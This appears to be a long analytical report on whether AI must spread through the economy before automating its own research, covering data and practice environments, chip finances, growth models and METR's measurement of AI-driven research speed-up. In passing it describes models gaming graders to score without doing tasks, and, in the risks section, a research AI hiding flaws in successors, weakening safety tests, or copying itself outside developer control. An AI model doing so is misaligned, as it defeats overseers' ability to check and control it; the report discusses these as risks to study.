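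AI can also do much of the work in other professions, at least in tests. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses realistic tasks that experts from many occupations helped create, and by early 2026 GPT-5.2 performed about as well as the experts. But benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three tasks from their own job.

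The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for GATE, the model of how AI automation affects the economy. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. The second was to write an article from data the writer supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again. The last task, copying a finished article to two websites, takes a person about two hours. An agent transferred the main text to one of the sites but invented the footnotes.

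The writer estimated a 50% chance that AI would succeed on its first try by around late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing, and late 2028 or early 2029 for the article. Developers have released much better models since then, so the failures do not show what AI can do now. The trial still shows that high benchmark scores did not mean AI could do the job, and that a task people find tedious but easy could be among the hardest for AI.

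Epoch AI also cites METR's tests of on-screen work, such as clicking through menus and filling in forms. The tasks AI could complete in these tests were 40 to 100 times shorter than those it could complete in METR's main tests, which are mostly software work. Task length was doubling about twice a year in both, which would put on-screen work about three years behind. AI research would then have a considerable head start over office jobs that depend on awkward software, though firms could reduce the gap by giving agents direct access to their data.

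People already use AI for a large share of the tasks in some kinds of work other than AI research. In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure that combines what AI could in theory speed up in each occupation with what people use Claude to do. According to The Decoder, customer service, data entry and market research all scored above 60%. But people often use AI as an assistant. Axios reported in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that people worked together with AI on 52% of the work on Claude's website and handed over the whole task in most of the rest.

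These scores and Anthropic's internal ratings measure different things, so comparing them does not show whether AI research or customer service is more automated. An occupation can score highly because many people ask Claude for help with its tasks, even if most employers have not changed how they work. Anthropic's internal ratings describe how much of the work AI does at one company, which has a strong incentive to reorganise around its own product.

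Erdil and Barnett's argument is strongest for the research tasks that AI has not yet taken over, such as deciding what to investigate, designing a new kind of model and noticing that a result makes no sense. These tasks take judgement, and an AI with enough judgement to run a whole research programme could probably also learn to do many jobs in insurance, law or finance. AI might therefore be able to do much of the world's office work before it can run AI research without people, or at about the same time.

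Even so, the developer's adoption lag would be much shorter than an insurer's or a law firm's. AI is therefore likely to be used to automate AI research before most office work, even if it does not become able to do AI research first. The insurer's AI might also need to learn things about claims that nobody has written down. It is less clear whether an AI that does AI research would depend on outside experience in the same way.

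## Can AI learn what it needs without being used across the economy?

Much of what an insurer's staff know about claims isn't recorded in any manual or database. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most valuable work depends on knowledge like this, and that AI will have to spread through the economy before it can surpass people at everything. Reed grants that AI could automate AI research, but doesn't expect a system confined to a data centre to then work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

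### Reed's argument from practice

Reed starts by claiming that AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while they were still far from able to practise law and still losing at noughts and crosses. Developers also put a lot of work into individual skills. Mechanize, which sells them training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix one failure in a frontier model. Reed sees no sign that automating AI research would suddenly make this piecemeal work unnecessary.

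Learning to do practical tasks requires data that developers mostly lack. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating a deal, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed compares training on such advice to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting coding models to their present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work.

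One reply is that better algorithms will make models more sample-efficient, meaning that they will learn from less data. Models have plenty of room to improve. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, at least 50,000 times as much. Making models bigger would not close the gap, since by Patel's calculation even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data to perform equally well.

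Reed replies that more efficient learning only helps a developer that has some data to learn from. If the developer has no information about which drone design would help Ukraine's army most, its model can't learn the answer, even if it learns a thousand times as efficiently.

Reed also doubts that simulations could supply the missing data. An AI that hasn't mastered a task may not be able to tell whether a simulated success would be a success in reality. Even in coding, according to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets, Reed adds that some information doesn't exist until people act. Even diners don't know how they will respond to a new restaurant before it opens, so a simulation of them has nothing to copy.

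An isolated system would therefore improve much more on its own tests than in the real world. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

The point about customers' reactions is the hardest to answer, but it doesn't show that AI needs broad deployment. A company can learn a lot about diners by opening three restaurants, and a pollster can learn about a whole electorate from a thousand voters. AI might likewise need some real customers but do hardly any of the country's paid work. Reed accepts that a developer could also recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

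### Patel's explosion through deployment

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks deployment could cause an intelligence explosion. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he points out that language models don't get better at a job by doing it, the way his human editors do. A model can adapt to his taste within a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Leaving notes for the next session helps only a little. Patel compares leaving notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once and then write advice for the next beginner.

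Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel expects that AI with this ability would lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of a model would work in many jobs and pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job at once. It might become superintelligent fairly quickly without any further progress in algorithms. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds a possible mechanism that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents would do jobs, then send what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches.

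Reed claims that AI can't become superhuman at most work without deployment. Patel claims that deployment could make it superhuman, but in 2025 he left open whether AI research alone might get there first. The explosion he describes also depends on a learning method that nobody had yet developed, whereas Reed's argument is meant to hold however well AI learns. Patel has since moved closer to Reed's view. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he says that in many fields the information AI needs exists only in scarce real-world experience.

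That essay also explains why a clear test of success isn't enough for training. A developer can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout to compare their attempts, because Amazon would block them. In coding, it can give each agent an identical copy of a program. Patel calls work that can be repeated this way "grindable". Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times, and the result may take months or years.

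Patel thinks a method called on-policy self-distillation might help AI learn from such scarce experience. A model that has spent a week on a project, and can still see all of that work, predicts the right next step better than the same model starting fresh. The developer then trains the fresh model to match those predictions, which stores the lessons in its weights. This doesn't require an automatic score for the work. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might give a week's work a thumbs up, and the model would learn from it.

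Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal, and the millionth to learn very little that the others had missed. If a thousand agents in each of a thousand occupations were enough, and each did one person's job, that would be a million agents. The United States has about 160 million workers, so AI there would have entered every field but would be doing less than 1% of the work, which is far short of broad deployment. Fields where rare events matter, such as disaster insurance, would probably need more agents.

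Continual learning could still encourage developers to deploy early. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but didn't release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from customers, that delay would give a rival four months of extra experience. This is a reason to expect deployment to come first if continual learning arrives before AI has automated AI research. It doesn't show that a developer with no rivals close behind would need to deploy.

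People disagree about how hard continual learning will be. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a much more optimistic forecast from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as something to come.

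Continual learning may also be less necessary than Patel thinks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that models could adapt to a job without being retrained. Few people have given a model all the documents, messages and past decisions that their work depends on. With that information and better systems for finding the relevant parts, Lambert expects models to adapt well enough that they appear to be learning continually.

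### Buying and building practice

Practice environments already give developers a partial substitute for deployment. One might be a copy of Airbnb's website, in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and a program checks its answer. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry that builds these environments for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. They reported that environments for maths and coding came first, but that demand was growing quickly for ones that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

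A task usually cost $200 to $2,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each. That is small compared with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

This market weakens Reed's argument about missing data. Patel reports that data companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill, including legal experts who write realistic merger documents and consultants who write market research. A developer can buy some of the experience these people gained at work, even if no law firm or consultancy uses its models.

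There are limits to what developers can buy, though. Experts can only pass on what they can demonstrate or explain, and someone has to find a way to score the model's attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees said models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, so a grader usually takes many revisions to get right. They also complained of carelessly made copies of websites that were too buggy to be useful. This is the gap between tests and reality that Reed warns about, but developers know about it and spend much of their effort reducing it.

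AI can help build the environments too. An AI agent produced 1,827 environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent collected data on a subject, wrote software tools for using the data, set a task, and wrote a program to check the answer. It then gradually made the task harder. In one example, a model had to plan a three-day trip in which the hotel's price determined how much it could spend on meals and tickets. It was easy to check whether a plan met every condition, even though finding one was hard.

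The model that DeepSeek used to create the tasks solved only 12% of a sample of 50. An AI can therefore set useful problems that it can't yet reliably solve, and doing so is easier than Reed's argument suggests. But the checking program could confirm only that a plan met the conditions, not that a real traveller would have liked the trip.

DeepSeek relied on this approach again for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It used no new algorithms in the later stages of training and attributes the important changes to automated production of data and environments. DeepSeek says the model can handle everyday coding and office work but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

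### Does practice carry over?

Developers would need far fewer environments if practice at one kind of work made models better at other kinds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But recent experiments show that some skills carry over, especially between similar kinds of work on a computer.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a model on tens of thousands of real software problems. The model edited files, ran commands and received a reward when its changes passed the tests. It also got better at other kinds of agent work, maths and general reasoning. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes agents trained entirely in 1,000 artificial environments based on everyday situations. The agents then did well on three sets of tasks from outside those environments.

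Other results are more mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports experiments with 92,000 problems from six fields. Models readily improved at maths, coding and science by practising in other fields, but they made meaningful gains in logic, simulation and work with tables only by practising in the same field. The researchers link this difference to how much of each field the models had seen in their initial training. An insurer's private procedures would be rarer still in that training data, so general practice might help with them even less.

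In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained small models on either maths problems or ordinary chat requests, with another AI scoring the chat answers. Training on chat improved maths and coding almost as much as training on maths did. But transfer was not equal in both directions, so practice on maths may be a less reliable way to improve open-ended answers. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees likewise said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

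These results count against the view that models learn only what they practise. They provide much less evidence about Reed's hardest cases, because the researchers measured transfer with other computer-based tests that give quick results. Going from fixing software to using an unfamiliar booking system is a much smaller step than going from office work to winning an election.

Patel sees developers' behaviour as evidence that transfer is weak. He argues that they wouldn't bother to teach models to make consultants' slides if they expected an automated researcher to learn everything else soon. But making slides brings in money now, so a developer might teach that skill even if it expected such training to be unnecessary in three years.

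### Learning after leaving the lab

People start jobs without first practising every problem they will face. Automated researchers might design a system that learns at least as quickly as people do and could pick up other skills after leaving the lab. Steven Byrnes, whom Patel quotes, compares such a system to skilled and enterprising immigrants, who find a place in an unfamiliar economy straight away.

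Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems. They could still make some progress, for example by training a system in 900 kinds of environment and measuring how quickly it learned the other 100. Games offer a similar test. Patel thinks EfficientZero, an earlier AI system, would probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to play it. The system gets more out of those two hours by playing dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one.

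A method that learns quickly in games might fail in an office, where goals are vague and nobody scores the results. A developer could find out by running trials at a few dozen companies, which would again require only limited deployment.

Patel has a different objection. He finds it very implausible that AI without a child's learning abilities could discover a humanlike learning method, which people have looked for for most of a century. But designers don't always need the ability they are trying to create. The programmers who built the first chess computer to beat a world champion could not have beaten him themselves.

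Even a very fast learner would have to wait for some results. If a skill took three rounds of feedback and each round took a year, the system would need three years however quickly it thought. It might still learn far more than a person in that time, because it could work on thousands of cases in parallel and share what it learned among its copies. A system could become excellent at telephone sales within days of deployment, yet take years to become equally good at running clinical trials.

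### AI research compared with everything else

Reed's argument is much weaker when applied to superhuman skill at AI research than to superhuman skill at everything. A developer has its own code, experimental results and records of its researchers at work. If it needs more data and has the chips, it can run another experiment. Reed himself treats coding as a clear exception, because Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Data on good research judgement are scarcer, but they also come from inside the company.

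For recursive self-improvement to continue, each model only has to be better than the last at AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to do AI research with no human involvement and plausibly build its own successor. AI could reach that point while still being bad at other jobs, such as managing a restaurant.

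Some serious risks require only skill at AI research. A system that did most of a developer's research could hide flaws in the training of its successors or weaken the tests meant to catch them. People might not be able to review the work quickly enough to notice.

Other risks require one or two more skills. Hacking is close to programming, and a developer can have thousands of agents attack copies of real software, where success is clearly measurable. A system that was superhuman at both AI research and hacking could break into banks and power companies, or copy itself onto computers outside the developer's control. Large-scale political persuasion depends on how people react, but a developer's existing chatbot users could supply many of those reactions. To help with biological weapons, a system would need practical laboratory knowledge as well as what is in publications. A person with a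 laboratory could provide the practical feedback, so this danger doesn't depend on hospitals or drug companies adopting AI.

An AI that could do without people altogether would need far more skills. It would have to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair whatever broke. Reed is probably right that it couldn't learn all this without extensive experience in the physical world.

Reed concludes that AI policy's growing focus on internal deployment may be a mistake. That would follow if the main dangers came from AI that was superhuman at everything. But a developer's models could become very good at hacking or at sabotaging their successors before they had any customers, so a government concerned about those dangers would still need to know what the models were doing inside the company.

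## Must a firm first earn money and obtain chips through wide deployment?

Customers give a developer money as well as experience. The developer uses the money to buy chips and run experiments on them, and the experiments lead to better models that attract more customers. If sales were the only way to pay for chips, recursive self-improvement would require sales first.

### Customers and investors

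*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That was easily enough to pay for its computing and infrastructure, which cost nearly $10 billion in the same three months, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive chips rented at short notice and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

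That had only recently become true. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection that the company would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion.

OpenAI relied on investors far more heavily. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion covered less than 40% of its $34 billion in costs. Google DeepMind has a different source of money, a parent company that earns most of its income from advertising.

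High revenue also doesn't require AI to spread widely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought it more than $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%), so their growing use probably explains most of the twelvefold rise in sales.

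Anthropic could keep its chips running for some time without any customers. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit. At its third-quarter rate of spending on computing, that would last more than three and a half years. If those costs kept quadrupling each year, as they have recently, it would last about 16 months. The longer estimate is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, which uses a roughly fixed stock of chips. Neither estimate accounts for salaries.

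Anthropic also planned to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November. The sale would raise $56–63 billion before fees. If computing costs were quadrupling each year, that would pay for only two or three more months.

Investors gave Anthropic these sums while its sales were growing rapidly, so its fundraising doesn't show how much they would invest in a developer that had stopped selling. Lenders also want some assurance. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which large investors lend the money for Anthropic's chips upfront, while the suppliers Google and Broadcom take on part of the risk that Anthropic won't pay. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast frontier developers can add computing power.

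Long-term contracts make it harder for a developer to give up customers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of that amount was non-cancellable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. A developer could put off the need for sales by borrowing against future ones, but larger loans would eventually require more sales.

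### What else a chip could be doing

A chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* roughly estimated that a typical developer used 60% of its computing power for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. It described these numbers as extremely rough. They probably overstate training relative to experiments, because final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. Outsiders rarely see how developers actually divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this division among three things that developers should report publicly.

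Suppose Anthropic did use 60% of its computing for customers in the third quarter of 2026. About $6 billion of chip time would then have brought in $17 billion, or $2.80 for each dollar. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to research would cost the company enough revenue to rent almost three times as many chips. The least profitable customers bring in less than $2.80 per dollar, so moving a few chips would cost less than this. But as long as more chips are available to rent, serving customers can give researchers more computing power than it takes away.

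That advantage shrinks when chips are scarce. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that chip rental prices rose about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, $5 billion, went on short-term rentals. Anthropic could therefore get chips within months, but these rentals cost significantly more than its long-term contracts.

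Renting existing chips also has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if they had taken over all the remaining chips, their combined stock would have been only three to five times as large.

Running AI models as researchers takes chips, and Inference Magazine raises the concern that copies of a developer's last model could fill the chips needed to train the next one. It argues that research is limited by experiments, so an AI researcher whose ideas were no better than a person's would not be worth running.

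Developers now run large numbers of AI agents, which can save more computing than they use by writing code, finding bugs and making training runs more efficient. Still, a developer that uses agents as researchers has to divide its chips among those agents, their experiments, the next training run and its customers.

### When it pays to hold a model back

A developer can use a new model for its own research whether or not it sells access to that model. Keeping the model private frees chips for research only if the developer serves fewer customers as a result. If it goes on selling an older model instead, customers continue to occupy the same chips, and any benefit from holding back the new one has to come from something else, such as secrecy.

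A firm may lose little revenue by keeping only its newest model private. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, although the company didn't release Mythos publicly until June.

Turning away every customer would be far more expensive. With the 60% figure, research would have 2.5 times as much computing power. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Inference Magazine thought ten times the computing power would make the company's main AI programme perhaps five times faster. On the same curve, 2.5 times the computing power would make it about 1.9 times as fast. A six-month halt in sales would then produce five extra months of progress and cost Anthropic $34 billion in revenue, assuming sales would have stayed at their third-quarter level.

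Tully reports that investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8–2.0 trillion, so $34 billion is less than 2% of that. A halt could pay for itself if a five-month head start increased the company's value by more than 2%. But many customers would move to competitors and might not return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter partly because its models had compared poorly with its rivals'.

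The length of the halt matters even more. Suppose one developer stops selling and lives off its savings, and its research computing stays at 2.5 times the original level. Another keeps its customers and quadruples its total computing each year, always giving 40% to research. The second developer has more research computing than the first after about eight months, and has done more research computation in total after about 14 months.

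Giving up all sales to free up computing power therefore makes sense only if the decisive period is likely to last about a year or less. A longer halt could make sense if chips are so scarce that sales revenue can't buy more of them, or if the developer expects its research lead to bring in far more money later. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A developer with that view has a strong reason to favour research over sales if it thinks the loop is close to running without people.

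### Better software, better chips and more chips

A developer can benefit from better software on the chips it already has. Two other feedback loops increase computing power. In one, AI helps design better chips, which run more AI. In the other, AI earns money and does work that leads to more chip factories and data centres.

| Loop | What increases | Who else has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Useful work from each calculation | Perhaps nobody |
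| Better chip designs | Calculations for each dollar or unit of electricity | Chip designers, manufacturers, data-centre operators |
| More chip factories | Number of chips | Equipment makers, builders, power companies, lenders |

Chip research has produced very large gains. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold and the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. Computing power therefore doubled almost five times for each doubling of investment, while most estimates for AI software are about one doubling.

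But a new design doesn't improve the chips a developer already owns. If an AI designed a chip twice as good and the developer replaced a third of its stock over the next year, its computing power would rise by only a third. Other companies would also have to make the chip, so the developer would have to share the design with its manufacturer, though it could still keep it secret from the public. Nvidia, for example, designs chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

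Making more chips involves still more of the economy. Twice as many chips of the same kind need about twice as much electricity and data-centre space. Existing factories can raise production quickly for a while. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of Google's TPU chips in a single quarter. Further growth requires new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

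A rapid rise in AI that depended on these loops would be hard to hide. Developers would place enormous orders, chip prices would rise, and builders would apply for permits and grid connections. Anthropic disclosed $895 billion in commitments in a public document because it wanted to sell shares. Suppliers would also see the demand and could charge more, so the developer would have to share its gains with them.

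The boom would spread money across many industries, but those industries would not necessarily deploy AI widely. Thousands of electricians might wire data centres by hand while insurers and hospitals used hardly any AI. A chip factory could hire people and buy ordinary machines, as it does now. AI would have to do much of the work in mining, manufacturing and construction only if the self-improvement loop had to run faster than people could build.

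A self-improvement loop that pays for itself needs more deployment. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier developers' revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year and their computing power three- to fourfold. On those figures, extra computing power more than pays for itself, although better software and new products also account for some of the revenue. Josh You and Lynette Bye estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. This growth can continue only while customers have more work worth giving to AI. 80,000 Hours expects that without good robots, AI would eventually run out of such work, and the next chip would earn less than it cost.

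According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect a fast takeoff tend to emphasise the software loop, which they think could produce an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots following. Those who expect a slow takeoff think chips and robots will drive growth over 5 to 20 years. In the slow scenario, much of AI's improvement comes from broad deployment.

### How much automation outside AI research?

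The loops can also reinforce one another, so AI research might need only a little help from the rest of the economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 model that combines the loops. The model divides the economy into the production of goods and services and several kinds of research, including research on AI software and on computing hardware. Progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI workers, and those workers can improve software, design chips or make ordinary products.

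Davidson and colleagues describe two sets of feedback loops. In the technological loops, AI workers do research that makes AI workers more capable or cheaper to run. In the economic loops, AI workers increase the economy's output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips. Growth becomes explosive if, once all the loops have had their effect, a dollar spent on running AI returns more than a dollar of output. Whether this happens depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly research becomes harder in each field, and how much of the work AI does.

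A simplified version of the condition, which leaves out much of their model, is:

s × r + 5c + m > 1

- s is the share of software research that AI does.
- r is the returns to software research.
- c is the share of chip research that AI does, and the 5 is the approximate return to chip research.
- m is the share of other work that AI does. A multiplier of about 1 covers both the extra goods and services and the new technology that AI produces in other industries.

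Suppose AI does all software research and r is 0.8, too low for software alone to cause an explosion. If the number of AI workers rises by 1%, better software makes them 0.8% more productive. If AI also does 5% of chip research, better chips add 0.25%. If it does 5% of all other work, the extra output pays for another 0.05% of computing power. The total is 1.1%, more than the original 1%, so each round of growth leads to a larger one.

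The formula also shows how much automation the loops need in other fields once AI does all software research:

| Returns to software research (r) | Automation needed in all other work, including chip research | Automation needed if chip research is the only other field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 2% |
| Above 1 | None | None |

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full model. Growth would become explosive once AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector, compared with about 14% in the simplified formula when r is 1. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. Automating 8% of all tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and the next few percentage points would have a much larger effect because the loops amplify one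 another.

Their best-known calculation assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the rest of the economy. In the model, output then becomes infinite, a singularity, within six years. Real growth would run into physical limits first, but the result suggests that AI could begin to transform the economy while people still did most of the work.

If AI did 5% of the work of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, it would be doing the equivalent of eight million jobs. That is substantial, but far less than most office work. The loop could need even less, because chip research matters so much more than other work. A developer might get most of the benefit by working with a few chip companies. The model therefore supports the claim that AI research may need some outside help, but gives much less support to the claim that it needs broad deployment.

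The result depends heavily on an assumption about work that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so more AI labour can always make up for slow human work. At a lower elasticity, the growth fades. The researchers think such bottlenecks are important and cite work on them by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, but also show that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough.

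The result also depends on chip research continuing to pay off as well as it has in the past. If the return to chip research were 2 instead of 5, the total in the example with r at 0.8 would fall from 1.10 to 0.95, and growth would not be explosive. Chip research could also need more physical experiments as AI took over the thinking.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that growth could take many decades to become extreme if the loops are only just strong enough. The six-year calculation leaves out bottlenecks such as physical limits on building computing power, which they say could slow the process. If a new chip factory took three years to build, an economy could complete only two successive rounds of factory building in those six years, however quickly AI designed the chips.

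## How much is AI speeding up research inside the firms now?

The six-year calculation assumes that AI does all software research. No developer had reached that point by late 2026, so measurements from inside the companies cover research that people and AI do together. The most detailed measurements are in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR wrote after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff.

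### What METR found at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

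The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic supplied scores for models it had never released, and METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) |
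|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR estimates progress at 1.9 times the old pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty about each model's score. A benchmark index has no natural unit, so the estimate also depends on what METR assumes about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

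METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate of the change. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 the less reliable number.

The overall judgement of "about 2" applies to tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can check. It rests on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

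METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought, AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. METR called this share very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

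AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That finding bears on whether a shortage of chips will stop the loop, but outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of forecasts. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,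 said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the pace estimate, which comes from benchmark scores. The 80% is harder to trust because it is a personal judgement and readers cannot see much of the evidence behind it.

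### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this labour uplift, meaning how many times faster the researchers would have to work without AI to achieve the same results. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The calculation has three steps.

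The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had originally supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

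In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

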